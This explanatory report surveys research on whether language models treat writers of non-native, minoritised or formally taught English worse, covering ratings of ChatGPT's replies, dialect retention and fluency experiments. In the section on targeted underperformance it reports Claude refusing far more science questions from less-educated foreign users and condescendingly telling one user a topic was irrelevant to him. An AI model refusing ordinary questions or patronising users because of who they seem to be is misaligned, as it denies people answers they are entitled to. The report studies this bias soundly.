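# Bias against non-native and formal English in language models

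## Which kinds of English are at issue, and where language models meet them

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to answer questions, rewrite drafts and assess writing. People all over the world write to them in English, and many did not grow up with the English of American or British newspapers. Researchers who study bias against non-native and formal English ask whether these writers get poorer answers, lower marks, edits that strip out their style, or accusations that a machine wrote their work because of their English.

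People argued over whose English counts as correct long before language models existed. In *Norms, Models, and Identities*, the linguist Braj Kachru recalls that as late as 1995, Prince Charles told the British Council that American English was "very corrupting". ChatGPT now typically produces Standard American English.

### Three groups of writers

A *variety* is a form of a language that a community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and conventions. Indian English and Standard American English are both varieties. *Standard varieties* are the ones that schools, publishers and employers treat as correct. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for Standard American and Standard British English, because they have by far the most prestige worldwide. It calls the other eight varieties in the study *minoritised*: African American, Indian,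 Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The word refers to prestige rather than number of speakers, since India has more speakers of English than Britain has inhabitants.

The word "regular" matters in that definition because outsiders tend to hear a different rule as a mistake, or even as a lie. Many speakers of Indian, African and Philippine English answer a negative question by agreeing or disagreeing with it, so a speaker who saw nobody answers "Yes" to "Didn't you see anyone?", where an American expects "No". The linguist John Gumperz described the case of a Filipino doctor who was tried for perjury in the United States after giving answers of this kind. The jurors acquitted the doctor once they had heard the linguistic explanation.

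*Non-native writers* are people who write English as a second or later language, such as a student in Seoul. Their English often shows traces of their first language (L1), and it differs from an American's partly because they are still learning. With practice they make fewer errors and use a wider vocabulary. By contrast, lifelong speakers of a minoritised variety, such as Scottish English, already have full command of it, and their writing will not become standard American English with practice unless they deliberately switch.

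Other people learned a different *formal convention* from their schools or professions, meaning a standard for serious writing that covers word choice, politeness, the order of an argument, and how directly to make a request. Their grammar may be flawless by British or American rules.

The groups overlap. An accountant in Lagos may speak Yoruba as a first language, text friends in Nigerian English and write reports in the formal English taught at school. But evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the others. Garbled sentences might make a request hard for a model to interpret. An ornate, grammatically perfect letter does not have that problem, but it may still be heavily rewritten or suspected of being written by software.

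### Kachru's three circles

The usual map of world English is Kachru's. He divided English-using countries into three concentric circles.

| Circle | Examples | Role of English | Speakers, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | United Kingdom, United States, Australia | First language of most people | Up to 380 million |
| Outer | India, Nigeria, Kenya, Singapore | Additional language of government, courts and schools, usually since colonial rule | 150 to 300 million |
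| Expanding | China, Egypt, South Korea | Foreign language, mainly for international contact | 100 million to 1 billion |

These figures are uncertain. Newer estimates for India (about 270 million) and Nigeria (about 125 million, including speakers of an English-based creole) together exceed the top figure for the whole Outer Circle. Kachru (1996), in *World Englishes*, estimated that there were two to four non-native speakers for every native speaker. He also pointed out that most English conversations in non-Western countries are between non-native speakers.

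Kachru also used the circles to describe who sets the rules of English, calling the Inner Circle norm-providing, the Outer Circle norm-developing and the Expanding Circle norm-dependent. Elsewhere he went further and listed Singapore, Nigeria, Kenya and India as norm providers alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

This is why "non-native" is a poor label for a Nigerian or Indian professional. About 128 million people in India spoke English in 2011, but only about 250,000 of them had it as their first language. By that measure, nearly every Indian who writes English is non-native. Yet a lawyer in Bengaluru may have had all her schooling in English and may use it every day, at work and socially, following norms she shares with her colleagues. She is not partway through learning American English. Kachru objected to language-teaching terms such as "interference" and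 "fossilization" because they describe a stable local usage as a failed attempt at someone else's.

The problem affects research data. Fleisig and colleagues recruited native speakers of each variety, so the lawyer could take part in their study as a native speaker of Indian English. Researchers who classify people by first language would count her as a non-native speaker.

Kachru's scheme sorts countries rather than people, so a Singaporean who spoke English at home from birth is placed in the Outer Circle along with other Singaporeans. He also left South Africa, Ireland and Jamaica out of his lists because he thought their situations too complex, although Irish and Jamaican English are among the varieties researchers now test.

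### What a formal convention looks like

Indian schools teach children how to open an official letter. Orchids International School's *Formal Letter Writing in English* gives "Respected Sir/Madam" as a common salutation, alongside plain "Sir" and "Madam". An invented example of the style is "Respected Sir, With due respect I beg to state that I have been suffering from fever since Monday." An American office worker would probably find that servile or old-fashioned, while a headmaster who taught the form would find it polite. An opinion piece in the Indian outlet DailyO criticises such deferential phrasing, tracing it to the British usage that arrived with the language and blaming its survival on a "quasi-feudal" mindset.

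*I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, by the writer Marcus Olang', recalls the 40-minute composition paper in Kenya's national primary-school examination, on which a child's place at a good secondary school could depend. Pupils learned to open with a proverb. They memorised lists of "wow words" so that their characters would stride purposefully or trudge wearily instead of walking. Each paragraph needed a strong topic sentence, and the conclusion gave the moral and, ideally, returned to the proverb. This is one man's memory, not a syllabus, but it describes in detail a skill that teachers drilled and examiners rewarded.

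Differences in the order of ideas are harder to spot than differences in vocabulary. Another invented letter puts its request last: "Our offices have worked together since 2019. In March a flood damaged our storeroom, and the staff have spent weeks recovering the records. We would therefore be grateful for two more weeks to submit the report." Many American readers would want the request in the first sentence, which other readers would find abrupt.

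Linguists sort variation in a language into dialects, registers (forms suited to particular occasions) and periods. The University of Birmingham's *Understanding bias and discrimination in AI* describes a proposal by the linguist Jack Grieve and colleagues that training data should represent all three. The salutation "Respected Sir" is regional, formal and old-fashioned at once. Training data could include plenty of Indian chat and still contain hardly any Indian official letters.

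### Contrastive rhetoric and its critics

*Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966), by the American applied linguist Robert Kaplan, is the founding text for the idea that the order of an argument depends on culture. Kaplan wanted to explain why foreign students who had mastered English grammar still got their papers back with comments such as "Lacks organization". He went through about 600 student compositions and concluded that the writers were following the paragraph order of their own languages.

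In his account, an English paragraph runs in a straight line, either from a topic statement to its examples or from examples to a conclusion. He wrote that Arabic speakers built paragraphs from parallel clauses, Chinese and Korean speakers circled the subject without addressing it directly, and French and Spanish speakers felt free to digress. He drew five small diagrams of these patterns, one for each group of languages. The comparison of writing conventions across languages became known as *contrastive rhetoric*.

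Kaplan wrote that the English order was neither better nor worse than any other, and he admitted that Ezra Pound and William Faulkner ignored it. But his evidence was thin. He took his model English paragraph from the Victorian historian Macaulay and compared it with classroom exercises by learners. His Korean example came from a student whose English he called weaker than the others'. He based his Russian pattern on a translated political article. He also discarded eight papers by Hindi speakers, five by Urdu speakers and four that he labelled African because there were too few to analyse, so his scheme offers no evidence on Indian writers and almost none on African ones.

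Kaplan came to agree with much of the criticism. In a later chapter in *Contrastive Rhetoric*, he called the earliest work "significantly flawed" because it had compared students' second-language writing with professionals' first-language writing, ignored differences in genre, and assumed that English had a single logic of its own.

Other critics objected to contrastive rhetoric as a whole. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) reviews their objections and responds to them. Spack disliked the labelling of students by their L1. Zamel rejected the picture of cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable". Kubota criticized the division into East and West, which she thought flattered Western writing. She also taught Japanese to English speakers, who should have written linear essays in Japanese if people carry their native logic into a new language, but many of them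 did not.

Connor's defence is narrower than Kaplan's original claim, and the evidence for it is better. Mauranen found that Finnish researchers put their main point later than native English speakers did and gave the reader fewer signposts. Kong found that business letters written in Chinese in Hong Kong justified a request at length before making it, which he attributed to the relationship between the firms, not to the language. However, the twenty sales letters from mainland China that Zhu studied had a linear structure. Writers do delay their main point in some genres, then, but this is not a national trait. The pattern can also fade. Upton and Connor found that job applications by Finnish, Flemish and American writers grew more alike over ten years.

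The 1966 diagrams can fairly be accused of stereotyping, but that is a poor reason to stop looking for group differences. Connor quotes Tannen's warning that ignoring them leads to misinterpretation and so to "discrimination of another sort". An examiner who refuses to believe that conventions differ will mark down writing that follows an unfamiliar one.

### Three places where harm can arise

A person's English can count against them when a model answers them, when it rewrites their text, and when it judges that text.

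The most familiar case is a model answering a question. Someone asks about a rash or a visa, and the reply misses the point, contains more errors or is condescending. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, list this worse service among the harms they connect with standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is inherently correct. They add that people who notice may start writing to the model in a standard variety, which puts some psychological strain on them. The difference is hard to notice, though, because users don't see the reply that a different phrasing would have brought.

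When a model rewrites a text, the writer at least has both versions. Asked to improve the letters above, a model might delete "Respected Sir" and move the two weeks to the top, and the writer may want those changes. Connor describes workshops that taught Finnish scientists to write European Union grant proposals in an Anglo-American style, because the funders expected it, and advised them to follow Finnish expectations when applying to Finnish agencies. Such changes do harm when the writer asked only for a spelling check, or when the reader, such as a headmaster in Pune, may expect the conventions the model removed.

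Writers have the least control when a model judges their text. A school may use a model to mark essays, an employer may use one to rank applications, and a university may run an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The writers did not choose the tool and may see only its verdict, yet they can lose a grade or a job because of it.

### How researchers look for it

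The cleanest design in principle is the *matched pair*, in which two texts have the same content or author but differ in language, so that researchers can attribute any difference in treatment to the language. But it is hard to keep the content the same. Suppose one request reads "My lease in Leeds ended on 1 May and the landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" and its partner reads "Landlord not giving deposit, what to do?" The second has less standard grammar, but it also lacks the place and the date, and anyone who left those out would get a vaguer answer. If researchers use rules or another model to produce the non-standard version, the result may also be a caricature that no speaker would write. Fleisig and colleagues used texts by real speakers partly because so much earlier work had relied on synthetic ones.

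A *comparison of populations* avoids caricature by using texts that two groups actually wrote, such as essays by native and non-native students. But the samples can also differ in topic, length, age, task, and above all proficiency, which is easy to mistake for nationality or L1. Kaplan's comparison of learners with Macaulay is an extreme case. In a milder case, a well-known test of AI-text detectors, the non-native samples were shorter than the native ones, as Smith and colleagues note, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

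Some harms, such as condescension, are hard to measure without asking people, so other researchers collect *ratings by native speakers*. Fleisig and colleagues gave ChatGPT messages in ten varieties of English and had speakers of each variety rate the replies to messages in their own. These raters have knowledge that outsiders lack, but different people, perhaps with different standards, rated the replies for each variety. The Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan, Irish and Jamaican messages also came from social letters, while the Singaporean ones came from text messages and the standard American and British ones from Reddit posts. Any gap in ratings between varieties could therefore be partly due to the type of message.

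Finally, there are *case reports*, in which people describe what happened to them. Olang' describes a proposal that was returned with a request for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Such reports can show how a misjudgement comes about, and they often reveal a problem before anyone has designed a study. Their main confound is selection, because people who feel wronged are more likely to write about it than people whose proposals were accepted. The reports therefore can't show how often this happens, or whether a Canadian with the same prose would have had the same reply.

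## How native speakers of ten varieties rated ChatGPT's replies

Fleisig and colleagues' 2024 study is still the broadest test of how ChatGPT treats different varieties of English. They collected native speakers' ratings and measured how much of a writer's variety ChatGPT kept in its reply. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are both obsolete, so the figures describe ChatGPT as it was then.

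The researchers took about 50 messages (at least 44) in each of the ten varieties from existing collections of informal writing. The writers mostly share personal news or exchange advice on places to visit. The messages come from very different sources because the team had hoped to use Twitter data, but the company had closed off researchers' access.

The researchers told ChatGPT that it was the recipient of the message and should write back. Native speakers therefore judged its replies as coming from a friend or cousin rather than an assistant. A stiff reply may grate in that role, even if nobody would notice the stiffness from an assistant.

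### What the replies kept

For each variety, the researchers listed ten distinctive features that linguists had already described. The Indian list includes loanwords such as "dupatta" and sentences like "Mohan is having two houses". The Singaporean list includes the particle "lah" and questions like "You buy what?" Two of the researchers independently marked these features in every message and in GPT-3.5's reply to it, and noted whether the spelling was British, American or neither. The table gives the average of their counts.

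| Variety | Source of messages | Features, messages → replies | Share kept | British spelling, messages → replies | American spelling, messages → replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Reddit | 295 → 230 | 78% | near 0% | 47% → 52% |
| Standard British | Reddit | 291 → 210 | 72% | 45% → 5% | 4% → 33% |
| Indian | Social letters | 73 → 12 | 16% | 59% → 9% | 0% → 36% |
| Nigerian | Social letters | 44 → 5.5 | 13% | 22% → 1% | 2% → 45% |
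| Kenyan | Social letters | 90 → 9 | 10% | 34% → 4% | 4% → 38% |
| Irish | Social letters | 26 → 1 | 4% | 58% → 2% | 1% → 27% |
| African American | Twitter | 63 → 2 | 3% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 11% |
| Scottish | Correspondence | 37 → 1 | 3% | 67% → 4% | 0% → 26% |
| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 → 1 | 3% | 28% → 6% | 1% → 14% |
| Jamaican | Social letters | 51 → 1 | 2% | 13% → 0% | 1% → 23% |

The gap between 78% and 2% is hard to interpret because the lists contain different kinds of features. The Standard American list includes the "-s" in "she eats", the "is" in "the dog is barking", and adverbs ending in "-ly". Almost any paragraph of edited English contains these, so GPT-3.5 would have produced them no matter who wrote to it. Eight of the nine British features it kept are also normal in American English.

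British vocabulary, such as "flat" and "loo", is the exception and allows a fairer comparison. The annotators counted 32.5 cases in the messages and 16.5 in the replies, so about half were kept. Indian loanwords fell from 17 to 7, Kenyan ones from 19.5 to 5, and Scottish ones from 21.5 to 1. ChatGPT still kept the largest share of British writers' words, but the gap between British and Indian writers was much smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

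ChatGPT's replies kept mostly vocabulary from the minoritised varieties, often because the model repeated a word it had just read. One Kenyan letter mentions good times "Particularly with beer, music, and nyawa-choma", and the reply refers to "our leisure activities, including beer, music, and nyama choma". The reply keeps the name of the grilled meat and corrects its spelling, but its wording is too formal and impersonal for a friend. Distinctive grammar almost disappeared. Kenyan writers left out an article such as "a" or "the" 31.5 times by the annotators' count, and the replies did so 2.5 times.

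Fleisig and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies kept more features of varieties from more populous countries, and suggested that the model had seen more text in those varieties. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin because there are only eight minoritised varieties, and the replies kept a single feature from each of four of them. Population is also a crude proxy for the amount of text online. There are nearly as many African Americans as Kenyans, yet the replies kept 3% of the features of African American English and 10% of those of Kenyan English.

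British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but in only about 5% of the replies to them. GPT-3.5 therefore defaulted to American English in particular, even when replying to writers of British English, the other prestigious standard.

Newer models still behave in much the same way. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests and put each one into six varieties and Standard American English without changing the content. They measured how much more dialect a model used when answering the dialect version than the standard one, and divided this by the difference in dialect between the two requests. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the model answers both in the same English. They ignored any run of four or more words copied from the request, so that repetition would not raise the score.

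Across five public chatbots, the score never exceeded 0.009 for African American English and ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling. Scores for Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, were surprisingly high, from 0.116 to 0.502, so some chatbots do reply partly in Pidgin when addressed in it. That may not help someone who writes in Nigerian English, which is much closer to the standard varieties. Kou and colleagues also used rules to generate their dialect requests, and real users may write differently.

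American English also remains the default. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* that explicitly asking for British English shifts models towards it but does not consistently remove the preference for American English.

### How speakers judged the replies

To find out whether replies in Standard American English were still good replies, Fleisig and colleagues recruited speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They filtered by nationality, asked people about their experience with the variety, and dropped 14 who did not know it well enough. Each variety had at least 11 participants, and the average was about 16. Each person read twelve messages and the reply to each. Six replies were ordinary ones from GPT-3.5, and the other six came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 after it had been told to imitate the writer.

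Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. For comprehension, they judged whether the reply showed that the model had fully understood the message. For stereotyping and demeaning content, they judged how much the reply reflected stereotypes or demeaning ideas about the message's variety of English or its speakers. Condescension meant treating the recipient as less intelligent, inferior or less important.

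Condescension of this kind can be subtle. The paper's sample survey page shows a reply to a Jamaican letter-writer who has apparently moved somewhere new and not yet made friends. The reply says, "Friends will come in time, don't worry," and later, "Shame about aunty Vina, but these things happen." Readers might find this affectionate or dismissive. The paper prints the page without any scores, so the example shows what raters had to judge but not how they rated it.

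The table shows the differences in average ratings. The last two columns cover minoritised varieties only.

| Quality | Ordinary GPT-3.5 replies: minoritised compared with standard varieties | GPT-3.5: imitating compared with ordinary replies | Imitating: GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | +16% | +11% | +12% |
| Demeaning content | +22% | not significant | 0% |
| Condescension | +12% | not significant | not significant |
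| Comprehension | −10% | −6% | +11% |
| Naturalness | −10% | not significant | not significant |
| Respect | +12% | not significant | not significant |
| Warmth | not significant | not significant | +9% |
| Friendliness | not significant | not significant | +8% |
| Formality | not significant | −15% | −17% |

These percentages are relative differences in average scores, not the share of replies that were bad. If replies to the standard varieties had averaged 2 out of 5 for demeaning content, a gap of 22% would put replies to the other varieties at 2.44. The abstract of Fleisig and colleagues' paper in the conference's online record gives slightly different gaps: 19% for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 9% for comprehension and 15% for condescension.

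Ratings varied considerably between varieties. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English especially condescending. Nigerian, Indian and Irish raters saw the most stereotyping. African American English was the only minoritised variety for which raters did not find the replies more stereotyping than those to the standard varieties. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found plenty of bias against its speakers. Nigerian raters thought the replies sounded slightly more natural than American and British raters did.

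Respect ratings also ran contrary to expectation, with replies to minoritised varieties scoring higher. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that speakers of these varieties may hear standard English itself as respectful. If so, a reply's wording can seem respectful even when the reply is condescending.

### Why the gaps are hard to interpret

GPT-3.5's ordinary replies contained almost no dialect, so mock dialect can't explain much of the stereotyping that raters saw in them. The cause could be the replies' content or tone, or the way the researchers set up the comparison.

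The biggest problem is that the standard varieties' messages came from Reddit and the others did not. A question to strangers on a city forum about renting a flat invites a practical answer, while a message to a relative about a wedding or an illness gives the model far more chances to be patronising or to use a cultural cliché. Only matched pairs can separate the effect of such differences from the effect of the variety of English.

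The question about stereotyping may also have widened the gap. A Nigerian asked whether a reply reflects stereotypes about people who speak Nigerian English will have some in mind, but an American reading a reply to an ordinary American Reddit post may struggle to think of any and so give the reply a low score for stereotyping.

The raters knew the study was looking for bias, because the consent form had "linguistic bias in ChatGPT" in its title and the survey told them that ChatGPT had written the replies to someone who spoke their own variety. Some of this is unavoidable when native speakers do the rating, but the researchers could have mixed in some replies written by people to show how harshly each group rates replies in general.

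Differences in the raters' standards may matter most for demeaning content. American and British raters gave scores within a quarter of a point of each other on most qualities, but they differed by more on demeaning content, which also showed the largest gap between standard and minoritised varieties. Prolific's participants live mainly in Europe and North America, so the person rating replies to a letter from Lagos may have lived in Manchester for years.

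The study shows that speakers of these eight varieties rated ChatGPT's replies somewhat worse on several measures than American and British speakers did, and that all eight groups found the replies more condescending. It is much weaker evidence that the writers' English caused the difference.

### When the model imitates the writer

If people dislike replies in standard English, a model could write back in the user's own variety. Fleisig and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. This part of the study is more reliable than the comparison between varieties, because the same groups rated replies to the same pool of messages and only the instruction or the model changed.

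When GPT-3.5 was told to imitate the writers' English, raters thought it understood the messages less well and stereotyped the writers more. Both effects were about as strong for the standard varieties as for the minoritised ones. When GPT-4 was given the same instruction, raters found it warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5, and thought it understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 had even in its ordinary replies. But they also thought it stereotyped the writers more than GPT-3.5 had when imitating.

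Americans and Britons also disliked GPT-4's imitations of their English. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their scores for stereotyping rose by 39% and their scores for demeaning content by 25%. For the minoritised varieties, stereotyping scores rose by 12% and scores for demeaning content did not rise. The gap between the groups shrank because scores worsened more for the standard varieties.

Participants in the study rated GPT-4's replies only when it had been instructed to imitate. The finding that GPT-4 stereotyped more than GPT-3.5 is therefore not evidence about the replies that GPT-4's users normally received.

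The raters' comments were more mixed than the averages. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was almost responding "like people like me". A Singaporean found an exaggerated reply in Singlish, the local colloquial English, "slightly cringeworthy", and a speaker of African American English was disturbed by the idea of chatbots reproducing that variety.

### Ratings since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated these 2024 ratings across several varieties with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current chatbots still strike Indian or Jamaican users as more condescending.

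One recent design would at least remove the problem of differing content. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) describes a study of speech models that used the same 40 questions in six accents, each in a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice. Participants rated the replies for harm, acceptability and trust. But two evaluators picked the replies by hand to include both harmless and potentially concerning ones, so the ratings can't show how common the concerning ones are. The study also tested accent rather than written grammar and vocabulary.

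Most other rating studies concern African American English and ask whether a chatbot should use it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans compared passages that people had written or spoken in African American English with versions completed by GPT, Llama and Mixtral models. They generally rated the models' versions as equal or better, including on whether a Black American might say such a thing. The scores for tweets suggest that this was because GPT exaggerated the dialect. Raters tended to disagree that the human tweets contained features of African American English (an average of −0.57) and to agree that GPT's did (0.99).

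Speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their variety, even convincingly. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues had African American evaluators rate chatbots that used African American English to different degrees. The chatbot that used Standard American English scored best on every characteristic, with an especially clear lead on trustworthiness and suitability for its role, and adding more dialect lowered the scores. But in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some African American participants had more fun with a chatbot that used their variety, while others felt that it was mocking Black culture.

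Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, found a similar reluctance for varieties other than African American English. They asked linguists and other native speakers of nine national varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Irish and Philippine English, which grammatical features people use and which ones a model should use. Depending on the variety, the annotators rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard linguistic database as unsuitable for a model's replies. Some of the features were out of date, but others are common in speech and still seem wrong coming from a machine. For example, every annotator recognised the "like" in "I am, like, really tired" as widespread but said that a model should not write it.

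The 2024 feature counts therefore don't necessarily show that a model fails a Singaporean user when it drops 97% of their distinctive features, since that person may want to be understood in Singlish without being answered in it. Even Smith and colleagues, who strongly criticise defaulting to standard English, accept that automatic imitation carries risks. Changing a user's spelling is harder to excuse, because an Indian user who writes "colour" is unlikely to feel mocked when a chatbot does the same.

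## Experiments that put the same request in different English

A low rating can mean that the reply was worse or that the rater was stricter. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and counting how many a model gets right when different people ask them or when the wording changes. Experiments of this kind all show that a user's English affects the answers, but the drop in accuracy ranges from about one percentage point to more than forty. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers produced the non-standard English.

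### Requests that people wrote themselves

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, recruited 124 people, 38 of them native English speakers. The largest groups among the rest were Dutch speakers (23) and Chinese speakers (11). Each participant saw a task with some text missing, along with the answer the model was supposed to give, and wrote the missing text. In one task, they read a sentence about legalised gambling and wrote a question that the sentence did or did not answer. The model then had to classify the question as answered or unanswered by the sentence.

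The researchers collected 12,519 texts for ten tasks and ran them through five models. The table shows how often the models were right on tasks with one correct answer. For the last two columns, the researchers told the model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and this description of the writer was either true or false.

| Model | No label: native / non-native writers | True label: native / non-native writers | False label: native / non-native writers |
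|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% / 81% | 84% / 81% | 83% / 83% |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 93% | 94% / 93% | 94% / 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% / 86% | 87% / 84% | 85% / 86% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% / 87% | 88% / 63% | 63% / 87% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% / 82% | 83% / 82% | 83% / 83% |

Without a label, non-native writers lost about one point at most. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Qwen and Sonnet, although Sonnet's rounds to zero. GPT-4o's gap widened to two points between people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as the United States and Britain and everyone else.

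Other tasks favoured the non-native writers. Participants wrote food reviews to match a given star rating, and GPT-4o correctly guessed the intended rating for 84% of the non-native writers' reviews and 77% of the native speakers'. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it usually guessed too high. Non-native writers also did slightly better overall on tasks such as paraphrasing a sentence or writing an article from a summary. But on these tasks the researchers measured how closely the model's reply resembled its reply to the original text in the dataset, which favours writers who stay close to that text. Native speakers tended to reword sentences freely, while non-native speakers kept the structure and swapped in synonyms.

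The participants made up their own questions and story sentences, even on the tasks with one correct answer, so the content varied along with the English. Most also rated their English at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale. The study is therefore good evidence that highly proficient non-native writers were at little disadvantage with these 2024 models, but it provides almost no evidence about beginners. It also provides little about Indian English, since only two participants gave Hindi as their native language.

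### Telling the model who is asking

The labels lowered accuracy far more than the wording did, at least for Sonnet. Its accuracy on non-native writers' texts fell from 87% to 63% when it was told to respond as if to a non-native speaker, and it fell just as low on native speakers' texts with the same label. Sonnet also gave 668 answers in Spanish and 25 in French, choices unrelated to the writers' own languages. Haiku often added an explanation when asked for only the answer, which the automatic marking could count as wrong. Many of these failures were therefore odd reactions to an instruction rather than misunderstandings of the user.

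Reusens and colleagues also asked the models to guess whether the writer was a native speaker before doing the task. GPT-4o correctly identified only 114 of the 4,264 native texts and 436 of the 8,255 non-native ones, partly because models often gave no definite answer. The extra question lowered its accuracy on the tasks about equally for both groups, to 85% and 84%.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. For educated foreign users and less educated Americans, the rate stayed between 3% and 4%. Claude told one user from a Russian village that the timing of ovulation was unrelated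 to his interests, which included fishing and old cars. GPT-4 and Llama 3 hardly changed their refusal rates, but their accuracy on the misconception questions fell for both less educated and non-native users.

However, the results are hard to interpret because many of the biographies are in caricatured broken English. One, for an astrophysicist from Mumbai, includes the phrase "English, not so perfect, yes?" A model could be reacting to her nationality, to what she says about her English or to how she writes it.

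The researchers also used anonymised biographies of real PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities. With these, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude did worse for the Iranian users, but on the misconceptions test it did better for the Chinese users than it did with no biography. In another comparison, Claude got 94.8% of the science questions right for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling, whose biography was otherwise almost the same. Prejudice about education seems to explain more of this than non-native English does.

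Experiments that state a user's identity but keep the question the same show how a model's answers change when it is told who is asking. This matters when a chatbot stores personal details between conversations. A stored profile could lead it to patronise a Lagos lawyer with flawless English. Only experiments that vary the wording can detect whether a model misunderstands people because of how they write. This might happen to someone in Ohio who types carelessly, even if the model has no information about where they live.

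### Prompt fluency, one dimension at a time

Even wording is a broad category. A non-native writer's request may have spelling mistakes, a small vocabulary or a confusing order, and these may not matter equally. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate them. They measured *prompt fluency*, meaning how proficient the English of a request is, with a rubric that teachers use for second-language compositions. It gives a score from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions:

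- content: how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- organisation: whether they follow a clear order
- vocabulary: range and choice of words
- language use: grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capitals and layout

The researchers started with 173,726 requests that real users had typed into chatbots for writing tasks, such as composing a message or editing a text. About 62,000 of the requests were in Chinese. A language model translated Chinese requests into English several times, each time imitating a different kind of writer, such as one with a good vocabulary and poor spelling. Filtering left 190,911 English variants, which form a dataset called FABLE. The least fluent version of one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while a fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine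 to classmates".

The researchers gave a random sample of 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This produced 170,000 replies, and another model scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers showed the scoring model a fluent translation of the request instead of the variant, so it couldn't mark a reply down just because the user's English was poor. They then used regression to estimate how much the score changed with each dimension of fluency, with the other dimensions, model size and text lengths held constant. They left organisation out of the regression because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

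The models mirrored weaknesses in a request's content, organisation and vocabulary, but mostly did not copy surface errors such as misspellings. A user who asks for a cover letter in vague, limited English may therefore get one that is free of mistakes but thin and plainly worded.

The overall quality of replies also rose with fluency. Each extra point on one dimension of fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in quality, and the largest rises were for content and mechanics. If two people asked for the same cover letter, and one scored 4 on a dimension where the other scored 2, the second person's reply would be 0.08 to 0.28 points worse. The top of that range is more than the gain from using a model ten times as large, which scored about 0.21 points higher.

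Weak writers are usually weak in several ways at once. The effects of the four dimensions range from 0.04 to 0.14, so a writer who is one point lower on all four would lose between 0.26 and 0.46 points in total.

Still, 0.28 is only a little over a quarter of the distance between "average" and "good" on the judge's scale. The comparison with model size makes it sound larger, partly because size had little effect on these scores. By the same estimate, a model a hundred times as large would gain only 0.42 points.

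### How solid the fluency result is

A model produced the variants by translating complete requests from Chinese and then making the English less fluent. Chinese speakers writing in English themselves may avoid ideas they can't express. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning. The less fluent versions were not noticeably less faithful, but some meaning was lost. The effects may also differ for speakers of other languages.

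A bigger problem is that "content" partly covers the information in a request, not its language. The translating model's instructions described the ideas at the lowest level as "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A human assistant would also struggle with such a request, even if its grammar were good. The judge saw the full request, so it could penalise a reply for leaving out details that the replying model had never received. Lost information is a less likely explanation for the effect of mechanics, because a missing comma rarely removes a fact.

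The judge was only moderately reliable. On 100 replies, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human raters' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its scores might also have favored richer vocabulary, even though a user with limited English might prefer plain words.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a tighter comparison, in which they took pairs of real Chinese requests with similar meanings and translated the two at different levels of fluency. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics again went with better replies. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar now went with slightly worse replies when everything else was equal. This is probably because the five dimensions rise and fall together so closely that regression can't reliably separate their effects, not because broken sentences help. This comparison and the finding that replies mirror a request's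 weaknesses are also each based on only three models. The general result, that less fluent requests get somewhat worse replies, is therefore more trustworthy than any ranking of the dimensions.

### Exam questions in learners' English

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, found much larger losses. They had a model rewrite six standard test sets in 18 regional dialects and in the English of learners from ten first-language backgrounds, at two levels of proficiency. They gave the questions to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Learner English lowered scores by an average of 10.9 points on knowledge tests and 22.6 on reasoning tests, while the dialects lowered them by only 1.3 and 4.7 points. Models generally did best with the English of French and Italian speakers and worst with that of Arabic and Turkish speakers.

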